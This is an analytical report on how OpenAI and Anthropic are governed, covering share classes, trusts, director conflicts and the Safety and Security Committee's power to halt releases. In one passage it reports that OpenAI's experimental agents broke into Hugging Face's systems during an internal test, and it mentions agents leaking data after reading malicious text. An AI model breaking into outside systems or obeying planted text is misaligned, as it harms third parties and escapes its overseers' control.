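The Foundation can remove OpenAI Group's directors, but Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets stockholders dismiss up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the remaining votes to pass. That figure would fall to about 83% if new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to a fifth. The stockholders could not choose the replacements, but the threat of removal might still make a director reluctant to oppose them.

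While the Foundation holds the Class N shares, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of its charter that states the mission
- agree to a deal that its charter treats as a liquidation, or to a sale of material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create or issue shares that carry a vote in the election of directors, with an exception for certain Class B shares
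- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares

The list protects the Foundation's control and the mission's wording, but it gives the Foundation no direct say in most business decisions, such as what to sell or lobby for. The main exception is safety, where the Foundation has a say through its Safety and Security Committee.

The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a charter change that would end its right to appoint directors, but the memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so the people the Foundation is supposed to supervise could vote to end that supervision.

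Because of the same overlap, the Class N shares could end up protecting management. Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their appointment power would chiefly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. The rights can serve both purposes, and the documents don't show which one the directors will pursue.

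### The mission without "safely"

A US nonprofit states its mission each year on a tax return, Form 990. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares OpenAI's nine returns. For 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 return, released in November 2025, OpenAI shortened the mission to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

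Critics focused on the missing word "safely". Gioino writes that every earlier tax return contained it, but in the wording she reproduces, it appears only in 2022 and 2023. Older returns used "safe AI technology" instead. The new text also dropped the promise to work unconstrained by a need for financial return, which had been in every tax return since 2016. This second change fits the restructuring more closely, since OpenAI was removing the caps on investors' profits.

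Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, also thought the deletion mattered little. He told Gioino for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) that the Foundation keeps its veto and that the attorneys general still require it to focus on safety. The law supports him. The directors' duty follows the certificate of incorporation, not the tax return, which is better evidence of how OpenAI's managers chose to describe their purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice also describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

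### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they designed their own governance structure before Altman's dismissal. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley et al., 2023) explains that the company added a special class of shares, Class T, to the ordinary public benefit corporation. A group of trustees holds these shares, which let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

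Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Investors therefore have no vote on who becomes a trustee. The trust's share of the board was to grow over time and as Anthropic raised money, reaching a majority by September 2027.

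On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Long-Term Benefit Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. Five weeks later Jay Kreps left the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, counted six remaining directors, three appointed by the trust and three not. He could not be sure of the split because Anthropic had not always said who appointed each director. He also counted only three trustees, all from outside AI research: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

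Kingston thought such a group could judge foreign policy and economic disruption well but was less suited to judging the danger of losing control of AI, although Bernanke had endorsed a book about that danger. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The trust doesn't run the company and can't dismiss the chief executive itself, so the quality of its oversight depends on whether the trustees choose directors who can question Anthropic's researchers.

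For most of the trust's history, critics focused on a different weakness, the power of a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The same critic obtained the charter from the State of Delaware for a sequel, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The charter contained the voting thresholds for modifying the trust, but the critic's main concerns remained.

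### What Anthropic told new investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus for its listing, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the authorised board |
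| F | A company that the co-founders own | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few specified matters |

Anthropic's Class N shares have nothing to do with OpenAI's. They carry almost no votes, whereas OpenAI's carry control of the board.

The single Class F share gives the co-founders 50.1% of general votes no matter how many shares Anthropic issues later. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can decide most stockholder votes. If the directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the chief executive, he would need the support of at least three other co-founders to vote the share against the board.

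The trust's directors are still a majority, so the Class F share alone cannot replace them. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the co-founders to overrule the trust with the employees' support. By his account, the employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on the shares they have pledged to charity. The people voting on the trust's future would then be insiders who had given away part of their financial interest in the outcome. That seems a better safeguard than a vote weighted by wealth, though those employees still work for the executives whom the trust's directors supervise.

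The co-founders' control can end. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. The Class F and Class E shares are then cancelled without payment. At that point, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board divides into three groups with three-year terms, which slows a takeover. From then on, the trust would have far more power than it had at the listing. If the Class T stock were lost, Anthropic's terms would still require directors to follow the public benefit provisions.

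Anthropic warned buyers that its structure could produce decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of Class A stock. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that the company might delay or abandon opportunities in pursuit of its public benefit. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic also cautioned that the interests of the trust and the co-founders may differ from those of other stockholders, and that the structure could obstruct a merger or an attempt to remove directors.

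These warnings make it harder for an investor to complain later that a costly safety decision came as a surprise, but they don't show that Anthropic will make such decisions. Mowshowitz's impression of the whole filing was that Anthropic played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety.

### Whether money wears down a mission

The legal scholarship is mostly pessimistic about OpenAI and Anthropic. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, notes that both companies restricted what stockholders could do, then gave large stakes in their future profits to other groups, which it calls "superstakeholders". It argues that these groups, which the restrictions don't bind, push the companies towards profit, a change it calls "amoral drift". It also argues that governance tools have failed to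 prevent this drift and will keep failing.

OpenAI's history up to 2025 fits this well. Microsoft and the employees reversed Altman's dismissal, although neither had a vote on the board. A year later, under pressure from new investors, the nonprofit's directors proposed giving up its control. The nonprofit kept control only because two attorneys general intervened, which suggests that the structure would not have been enough without them.

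Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, blame the guardians of the mission more than the investors. They name the danger after the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board whose members chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven US states sold pension fund holdings worth nearly $1 billion. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the result the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

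Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors hoped to make the company safer but left it with Altman in charge and several safety researchers gone. He overstates when he says that every director who cared about safety has left, since Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat. The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is also loose, because Unilever owned the brand and could dispose of it, whereas OpenAI's investors cannot sell off its nonprofit. Fried counts only three companies that have tried such guardians, which is very few to generalise from.

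Fried prefers Anthropic's design because, as he and Reiter describe it, a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove its directors. He expects trustees who know this to influence the company's direction without going too far. But trustees who back down whenever investors object strongly enough will be weakest in the disputes the trust exists to settle. Whether his preference is right depends on what happens when neither side backs down. If the board usually loses, as OpenAI's did in 2023, a trust with modest influence achieves more than one with absolute power that it can use only once.

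Companies reply that if the most careful developer refuses investors' money and falls behind, its standards will affect nobody. In announcing the restructuring, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and that its stake would grow with the company's success. Anthropic argued in its prospectus that frontier capability and safety reinforce each other. By Mowshowitz's reading, it also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it didn't use its AI to speed up its own research.

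This argument has some merit, since a laboratory without computing power cannot test safety methods on the most capable models. But it supports any concession investors ask for, so it doesn't help a board decide which ones to refuse. OpenAI's record also casts doubt on how much it had to concede. Its leaders first presented ending nonprofit control as one of the business's needs, yet investors kept raising the company's valuation after the attorneys general made OpenAI keep that control.

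Anthropic's fundraising is further evidence that investors will tolerate a mission structure. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. No investor could have threatened it then by withholding a payment, as Microsoft could have threatened OpenAI in 2023. But Anthropic has also promised to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts that it cannot cancel, so a board that wanted to slow down for safety reasons would still have to pay most of that money. Commitments of that size can push a company towards growth even without pressure from investors.

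Nobody has recorded a case of Anthropic's trust opposing management, so its powers remain untested. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told worried investors and customers in November 2023 that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But directors elected by the trust could still dismiss a chief executive, and employees could still threaten to leave. Fan and Nguyen, comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, propose changing corporate law to require a safety committee on every AI startup's board, so that less depends on each company's own design.

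### What a stock market listing changes

A company that lists its shares must explain its governance to the public. Before Anthropic listed, a critic had to request the charter from Delaware to learn how stockholders could change the trust. The prospectus described the share classes, the co-founders' control and the circumstances in which that control ends.

A listing also brings in stockholders who never negotiated with the founders. They can sell at any time, and executives and staff can see every day in the share price what investors think of a decision. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because it is a public benefit corporation. A lower share price makes raising money and paying employees in stock more expensive, though it doesn't remove a director. After a listing, staff can also sell their shares on the market,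 so they depend less on a single private sale like the one Altman's dismissal endangered.

Anthropic's new stockholders gained little voting power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that all Class A holders together have 49.9% of general votes. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

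The listing also seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Before the prospectus was public, Fried described that power as belonging to investors. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so outside investors can't win even a simple majority on a general vote without them. If the same votes count towards changing the trust, the check that Fried admired has passed from investors to the co-founders and employees. That would protect the trust from outside investors but make it more dependent on the people its directors oversee.

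For OpenAI, the question is whether the Class N rights would survive a listing. The memorandum does not mention a listing, but it ties the Foundation's control to its ownership of the Class N shares, so selling stock to the public would not end that control by itself. Under the item on new voting shares, OpenAI Group would generally need the Foundation's written approval to sell shares that carry a vote in the election of directors, but not to sell shares without one. In his October 2025 announcement, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit remains in control, but he made no promise about what would happen after a listing.

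Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI, facing a low valuation because of its structure, asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The memorandum ends only if both parties consent in writing, so California's attorney general could refuse. The Foundation could still give up its Class N shares under the existing terms, and prospective stockholders can check OpenAI's prospectus for any conditions under which it would do so.

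## Choosing directors and handling their conflicts of interest

The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and nine of its 11 members sit on both boards. Several of them run or invest in businesses that deal with OpenAI. Whether the Foundation keeps the company to its mission therefore depends on who these directors are and how they handle decisions that affect their other interests.

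### What makes a director independent

An independent director has no personal reason to favour management's side of a question. Working for the company is the most obvious disqualification, but owning part of a supplier or running a firm that relies on the company's products can also compromise a director's independence.

The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, which outsiders can check, and they must have no relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment". That wording is strict because it covers conflicts that might affect a director's judgment as well as those that do. But OpenAI Group's own board decides whether a director meets this condition.

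This is a weak test because the directors are ruling on their colleagues and, in effect, on themselves. A director whose company buys from OpenAI has little reason to object to another in the same position. In a September update on the restructuring agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to explain the standard its board uses. California's attorney general would also find a bad ruling hard to challenge. Because the memorandum makes the board's determination the test, he would probably have to show that the directors had not made it honestly, which is harder than showing they were wrong.

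The number of OpenAI directors who count as independent depends heavily on the standard used. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes every director except Altman as independent, and on that basis eight of OpenAI Group's nine directors qualify. Not For Private Gain found that six of the nine, including Altman, have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. If those ties disqualify them, only three directors are independent, two short of a majority.

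The memorandum also requires OpenAI Group to have three committees, for audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance, each made up entirely of independent directors. Under the stricter count, the same three people would have to fill all of them. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Robin Vince would chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. Vince runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer, so the board apparently does not consider a customer relationship disqualifying.

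A firmer test would leave less to the board's judgement. Stock exchanges do this with fixed limits, for example on how much business a company can do with a director's firm before the director stops counting as independent. Listing its shares might not subject OpenAI to all of these rules, since the Foundation's control could qualify it for the same kind of exemption that Anthropic has. OpenAI could instead publish its own limits and let the directors who serve only the Foundation apply them.

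### OpenAI's appointments since 2023

*OpenAI Board of Directors* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024) lists seven directors in March 2024: Altman, the interim directors Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and three newcomers from large organisations. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Fidji Simo ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. None of the seven was an AI researcher, as Sutskever had been, or a specialist in AI policy, as Toner had been.

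By the restructuring in October 2025, Simo had left and three directors had joined: Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Adebayo Ogunlesi of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* lists Summers as a director then. He has since left, reducing the Foundation's board to eight.

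OpenAI added Vince and David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, to both boards on 21 July 2026, the day it disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The OpenAI Foundation stressed their experience of running global institutions. Vince had been chief risk officer and treasurer at Goldman Sachs, a good background for an audit committee in a company preparing to list its shares. But Nubank is an OpenAI customer, and OpenAI's website profiles both Nubank and Goldman Sachs.

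Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. The Foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer, rather than a director, on OpenAI Group's board. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded a nonprofit research centre, and he advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models.

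Christiano is an unusual choice for OpenAI's board because he thinks the company is not yet safe enough. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, quotes him as writing that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce that risk considerably if it rose to the occasion.

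He has his own conflict of interest, which he handles by stepping back from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job. The government therefore loses his help on the work he knows best. The Foundation's announcement does not mention whether he still owns shares from his time at OpenAI, which is worth knowing about any former employee who becomes a director.

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have a second director who serves only the Foundation, in addition to the chair of the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano was appointed seven weeks before that deadline. The memorandum specifies "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), and *Our structure* similarly promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there. Read literally, this wording required a current director to give up a seat on OpenAI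 Group's board. OpenAI instead added Christiano as a new director and kept the existing directors in their seats.

Delaware's condition is looser. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, it requires two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Christiano's appointment clearly meets it. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site that grades the company's compliance, accepted that he also satisfied California's condition but called the appointment the bare minimum.

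In late October 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors. Most of the interests below come from Not For Private Gain's list.

| Director | Boards | Interest that bears on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Both | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Both | OpenAI's chief executive; investor in several of its business partners |
| Adam D'Angelo | Both | Runs Quora, a major customer; owns shares in the chip maker Cerebras |
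| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Both | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Both | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Both | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Both | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Foundation only | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation only | Former OpenAI researcher; government adviser on AI |

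### Counting the votes

With all 11 directors voting, a resolution of the Foundation's board needs six votes. Kolter and Christiano therefore need the support of four of the nine directors who also sit on the company's board, and those four would be voting to overrule a board they belong to. To remove Altman from the company's board, they would in practice need four of the other eight, because he is one of the nine.

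The appointments since the restructuring have not made this easier. In October 2025 the Foundation had nine directors, and Kolter needed four others for a majority. When Vélez and Vince joined, he needed five, and Christiano's vote brought that back to four. If one of the directors on both boards had also left the company's board, as the memorandum's wording suggests, the Foundation would have three directors of its own, who would need three more votes for a majority.

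Kolter and Christiano have no vote on OpenAI Group's board. The memorandum guarantees the chair of the Safety and Security Committee a place at every meeting of the board and its committees, along with the information directors regularly receive, but it does not guarantee the same to the other director.

The committee has its own powers over safety, so the count matters most for other decisions, such as who runs the company and whether the Foundation keeps its Class N shares. It also matters indirectly for safety, because the committee's authority can change and the memorandum requires only that the Foundation notify the attorney general before making a material change.

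### What directors and executives own

Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, but he is a large investor in companies that deal with it. On 12 May 2026, during *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine such companies and the value of Altman's holdings at the end of 2025. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* gives four of the figures:

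- $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant
- $633 million in the payments company Stripe
- $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs
- $3.2 million in Cerebras

Most chief executives own shares in the company they run, so they gain when it negotiates favorable terms, whereas Altman can gain when OpenAI pays its partners generously.

Helion is the most serious case. Altman first invested in 2015 and put in $375 million in 2021. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. The two companies signed an agreement on future energy supplies in 2024, though Helion still has no revenue. Citing press reports, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote that Altman had also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The investment would have valued Helion at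 roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion, and raised the paper value of Altman's stake from $1.7 billion to about $11 billion.

OpenAI did not make the investment, which Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026) attributes to protests inside the company. The article, which is hostile, also says that Thrive Capital, a major OpenAI investor, bought into Helion in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion, raising the value of Altman's stake to at least $4.1 billion.

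OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is far larger, but Altman's stake in the company is far smaller. Molo put the computing deal at $10 billion, while the *OpenAI Report Card* puts it at $20 billion and dates it to about two months after the restructuring. Altman's $3.2 million holding is unlikely to sway him, since Forbes estimates his fortune at $4 billion. The campaigners add that D'Angelo and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also own Cerebras shares. D'Angelo's holding matters more than Altman's because OpenAI counts D'Angelo as independent, but the campaigners do not give its size.

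Taylor chairs both boards while running Sierra, which the *OpenAI Report Card* describes as one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". As a customer, he benefits from low prices and early access to new models, which could bias him if he has to vote on delaying one. But commercial ties do not determine how a director will vote. D'Angelo was already running Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

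Routine filings disclose little of this. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the nonprofit counted eight of its nine directors as independent and answered "No" to questions about business transactions with directors or companies they control. Those answers may well be accurate, because the questions cover only the nonprofit itself, which had one employee, and a director's company counts only if insiders have 35% control of it. Altman owned about 31% of Helion, according to figures from the trial.

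### Stepping aside from a decision

OpenAI handles such conflicts through recusal, meaning the person with the conflict takes no part in the decision. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and that he did not sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the companies were exploring a larger deal.

Molo also asked about OpenAI's content deal with Reddit in May 2024. Altman's stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million when the company went public that year, and Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that he had other people in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

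By his account, Altman stayed out of the Helion agreement, but he took part in the Reddit talks and left the final approval to others. Board approval of a conflicted deal can be proper if the directors know how much the executive stands to gain, but it is a weaker protection than recusal because the executive has already shaped the terms.

Even real recusal can come too late, as Altman had recommended Helion to the board before he stepped back. The employees who work on such a deal still report to him, and press accounts quoted by the House Oversight Committee describe staff who avoided a Slack channel about the Helion investment because they feared their messages might end up in court. The executive who takes over may not be neutral. According to the committee's letter, Brockman holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund.

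Directors also have to know about an interest before they can ask anyone to step aside. The Wall Street Journal reported that the directors in 2023 knew too little about Altman's investments to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The new board created an audit committee to review conflicts, but OpenAI has not published details of the committee's work or its conflict of interest policy. A credible policy would make executives and directors register their holdings, and would send any deal with a company on that register to directors without a stake before negotiations begin. An annual list of recusals would let outsiders see whether OpenAI follows the policy.

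### The inquiries

James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026. His committee is investigating whether nonprofits' investments in startups artificially raise the value of companies in which the nonprofits' executives or directors hold interests. Comer asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee and, by 22 May, all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict policies. The letter makes no finding against Altman. The House committee wants the information for possible legislation.

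Four days later Austin Knudsen, Montana's attorney general, and nine other Republican attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, asking it to apply especially strict scrutiny to OpenAI's filings. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* quotes their allegation that Altman has "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) explains that the states care because their pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once pooled investment funds include the company.

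The ten states that wrote to the SEC and the ten that have sued OpenAI are different groups, though Florida is in both. The SEC declined to comment. Altman has rejected Musk's claims, and the verdict in their trial did not settle whether any of these dealings was improper.

OpenAI's prospectus may reveal more than either letter, since a company selling shares to the public has to describe its deals with insiders and large shareholders. Wallstreetcn, summarising The Information's report on OpenAI's confidential filing, says that 45% of the company's first-quarter spending went to related parties. Much of that seems to have gone to investors such as Microsoft for computing power, so the figure is little help in assessing directors' personal holdings.

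### Overlap or separation

OpenAI says its boards overlap to help the mission and commercial success advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance". These reasons have some merit. Directors who sit on both boards hear about plans and problems when the company's board does. A Foundation board with no presence at the company could end up as poorly informed as Toner said the earlier board was about ChatGPT's launch. Separate boards could also disagree about strategy and give staff contradictory instructions.

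Kolter's position weakens the argument that Foundation directors need seats on both boards to stay informed. He attends the company's board meetings and receives its board papers without a vote or any duty to its stockholders. Overlap mainly adds agreement between the boards, which is a drawback when one is supposed to check the other.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which belongs to a coalition critical of OpenAI, told Route Fifty that the arrangement contains "a bazillion conflicts of interest" (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Campaigners cite the precedent of California's nonprofit health insurers, which became for-profit companies in the 1990s. Blue Cross of California gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that the foundations created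 in such deals were governed separately from the companies that funded them. The precedent fits imperfectly, because those foundations mainly had to give money away, while the OpenAI Foundation also has to supervise an AI company and needs directors who understand it.

The restructuring agreements require both boards to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, so on paper, directors who sit on both have no conflicting duties there. Their duties do conflict when the Foundation and the company have opposing financial interests. Not For Private Gain gives the example of OpenAI's reported proposal that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI has not clarified whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, which could include the Foundation's. New shares would dilute every stockholder. If the Foundation supplied the whole 5%, it would lose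 roughly a fifth of its holding, while the other investors would lose nothing. Nine directors would owe duties to both the Foundation and the company.

The same problem affects the Foundation's everyday resources. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to free staff and technology from the company and lets the Foundation's board decide what is reasonable if the two disagree, so the overlapping directors would be both requesting the resources and supplying them. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive either. Altman had signed the nonprofit's 2024 tax return as its president and chief executive in November 2025, after the restructuring.

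The memorandum addresses these conflicts by having the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train the overlapping directors each year on the duties they owe to each board. Training may help a director who has failed to notice a conflict, but it does not change what anyone stands to gain. The compliance officer also works for the company whose commercial interests the directors must sometimes set aside. Independent legal advice would probably help more. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

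Anthropic keeps the two jobs further apart. It says its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they do not profit if the directors they elect are lenient with management. The disadvantage is that the trustees are further from the company's work.

Anthropic's board is less protected than OpenAI's in one respect. Anthropic's president sits on its nominating committee, while the memorandum keeps managers off OpenAI's equivalent. Directors elected by the trust can also have business ties to the company. Vas Narasimhan runs Novartis, and investors should ask how much Novartis spends on Anthropic's products, and ask the same about BNY and OpenAI.

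OpenAI could get most of the benefit of separation and still keep the Foundation informed by filling a majority of the Foundation's seats with directors who are only observers on the company's board, as Kolter and Christiano are. On a Foundation board of 11, that would take six such directors, four more than it has.

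## Reviewing a model and stopping its release

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano cannot outvote the nine OpenAI Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board, but both belong to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the company from releasing a model. By Kolter's account, the committee has formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. The power to stop releases did not help in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during an internal test, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

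### The committee and its powers

OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024, when the company had just begun training its next major model. At first the committee could only advise the full board, and it had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and make recommendations. Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he was helping to supervise decisions that he and his managers had made.

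Altman stepped down from the committee that September. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the group would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Kolter, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members. According to Fortune (2024), the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. Accounts differed on whether the committee could delay a launch alone. The Decoder described it as sharing that power with the full board, where Altman had a vote. OpenAI (2025) later attributed the power to the committee without mentioning the board.

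The restructuring agreements clarified the committee's authority. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds for release.

Since the restructuring, the Foundation and OpenAI Group have been separate corporations, so the Foundation's committee cannot ordinarily give orders to the company. The Foundation could replace the company's directors, but that is a slow way to stop a launch. The memorandum therefore requires a contract between the two corporations that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give California's attorney general a copy of the contract.

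OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked it to release both. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the company must wait for the committee's approval or may go ahead unless the committee objects. The difference would matter most when the committee was busy or badly informed, because its silence would block a release under the first rule and allow one under the second.

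On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors, like the committee, must consider only the mission. The memorandum rules out stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest", so a director cannot properly vote for a release to avoid losing a customer. But a director might sincerely believe that humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. That director could see a quick release as serving the mission, and could then consider much of the commercial case for it.

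Former OpenAI director Helen Toner said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that all the leading companies will say they want to build the technology the right way, but the question is whether the public can trust them to when "there's a competitor breathing down their neck".

The committee's membership also weakens its independence. Just after the restructuring, it had four members, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board (Fortune, 2025). Christiano has since joined. If nobody has left and the committee decides by majority, he and Kolter need one more vote to halt a release, whereas they would need four more on the full Foundation board.

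### What counts as safety and security

Both the mission-only duty and the committee's approval right apply to "safety and security", and OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets those words.

In an interview published in The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said the committee's concerns went beyond threats to human existence to "the entire swath of safety and security issues" in widely used AI systems. He mentioned AI agents that might leak data after reading malicious text, and the security of model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. The article also lists chatbots so badly designed that they harm people's mental health.

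A narrower reading would cover only the catastrophic risks that OpenAI tracks in its safety framework, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The directors would then weigh revenue against other interests, as they usually do, when deciding on a chatbot feature that made lonely users more dependent on ChatGPT. The memorandum requires OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers, but in a separate paragraph that does not mention the committee. A lawyer could treat that paragraph as an example of a safety issue or as a sign that such risks are outside the committee's job.

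Not For Private Gain has also asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The committee might have approved the model long before, but the contract raises a new question about how the model will be used. Whoever decides whether such a question concerns safety also decides whether the committee hears it. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a few sentences of the Foundation's contract with the company.

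### From staff tests to the committee

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a policy for identifying and containing the most dangerous capabilities, to decide whether to release a model. The framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research, where models could speed up their own improvement. It requires OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches a "critical" capability in any of them.

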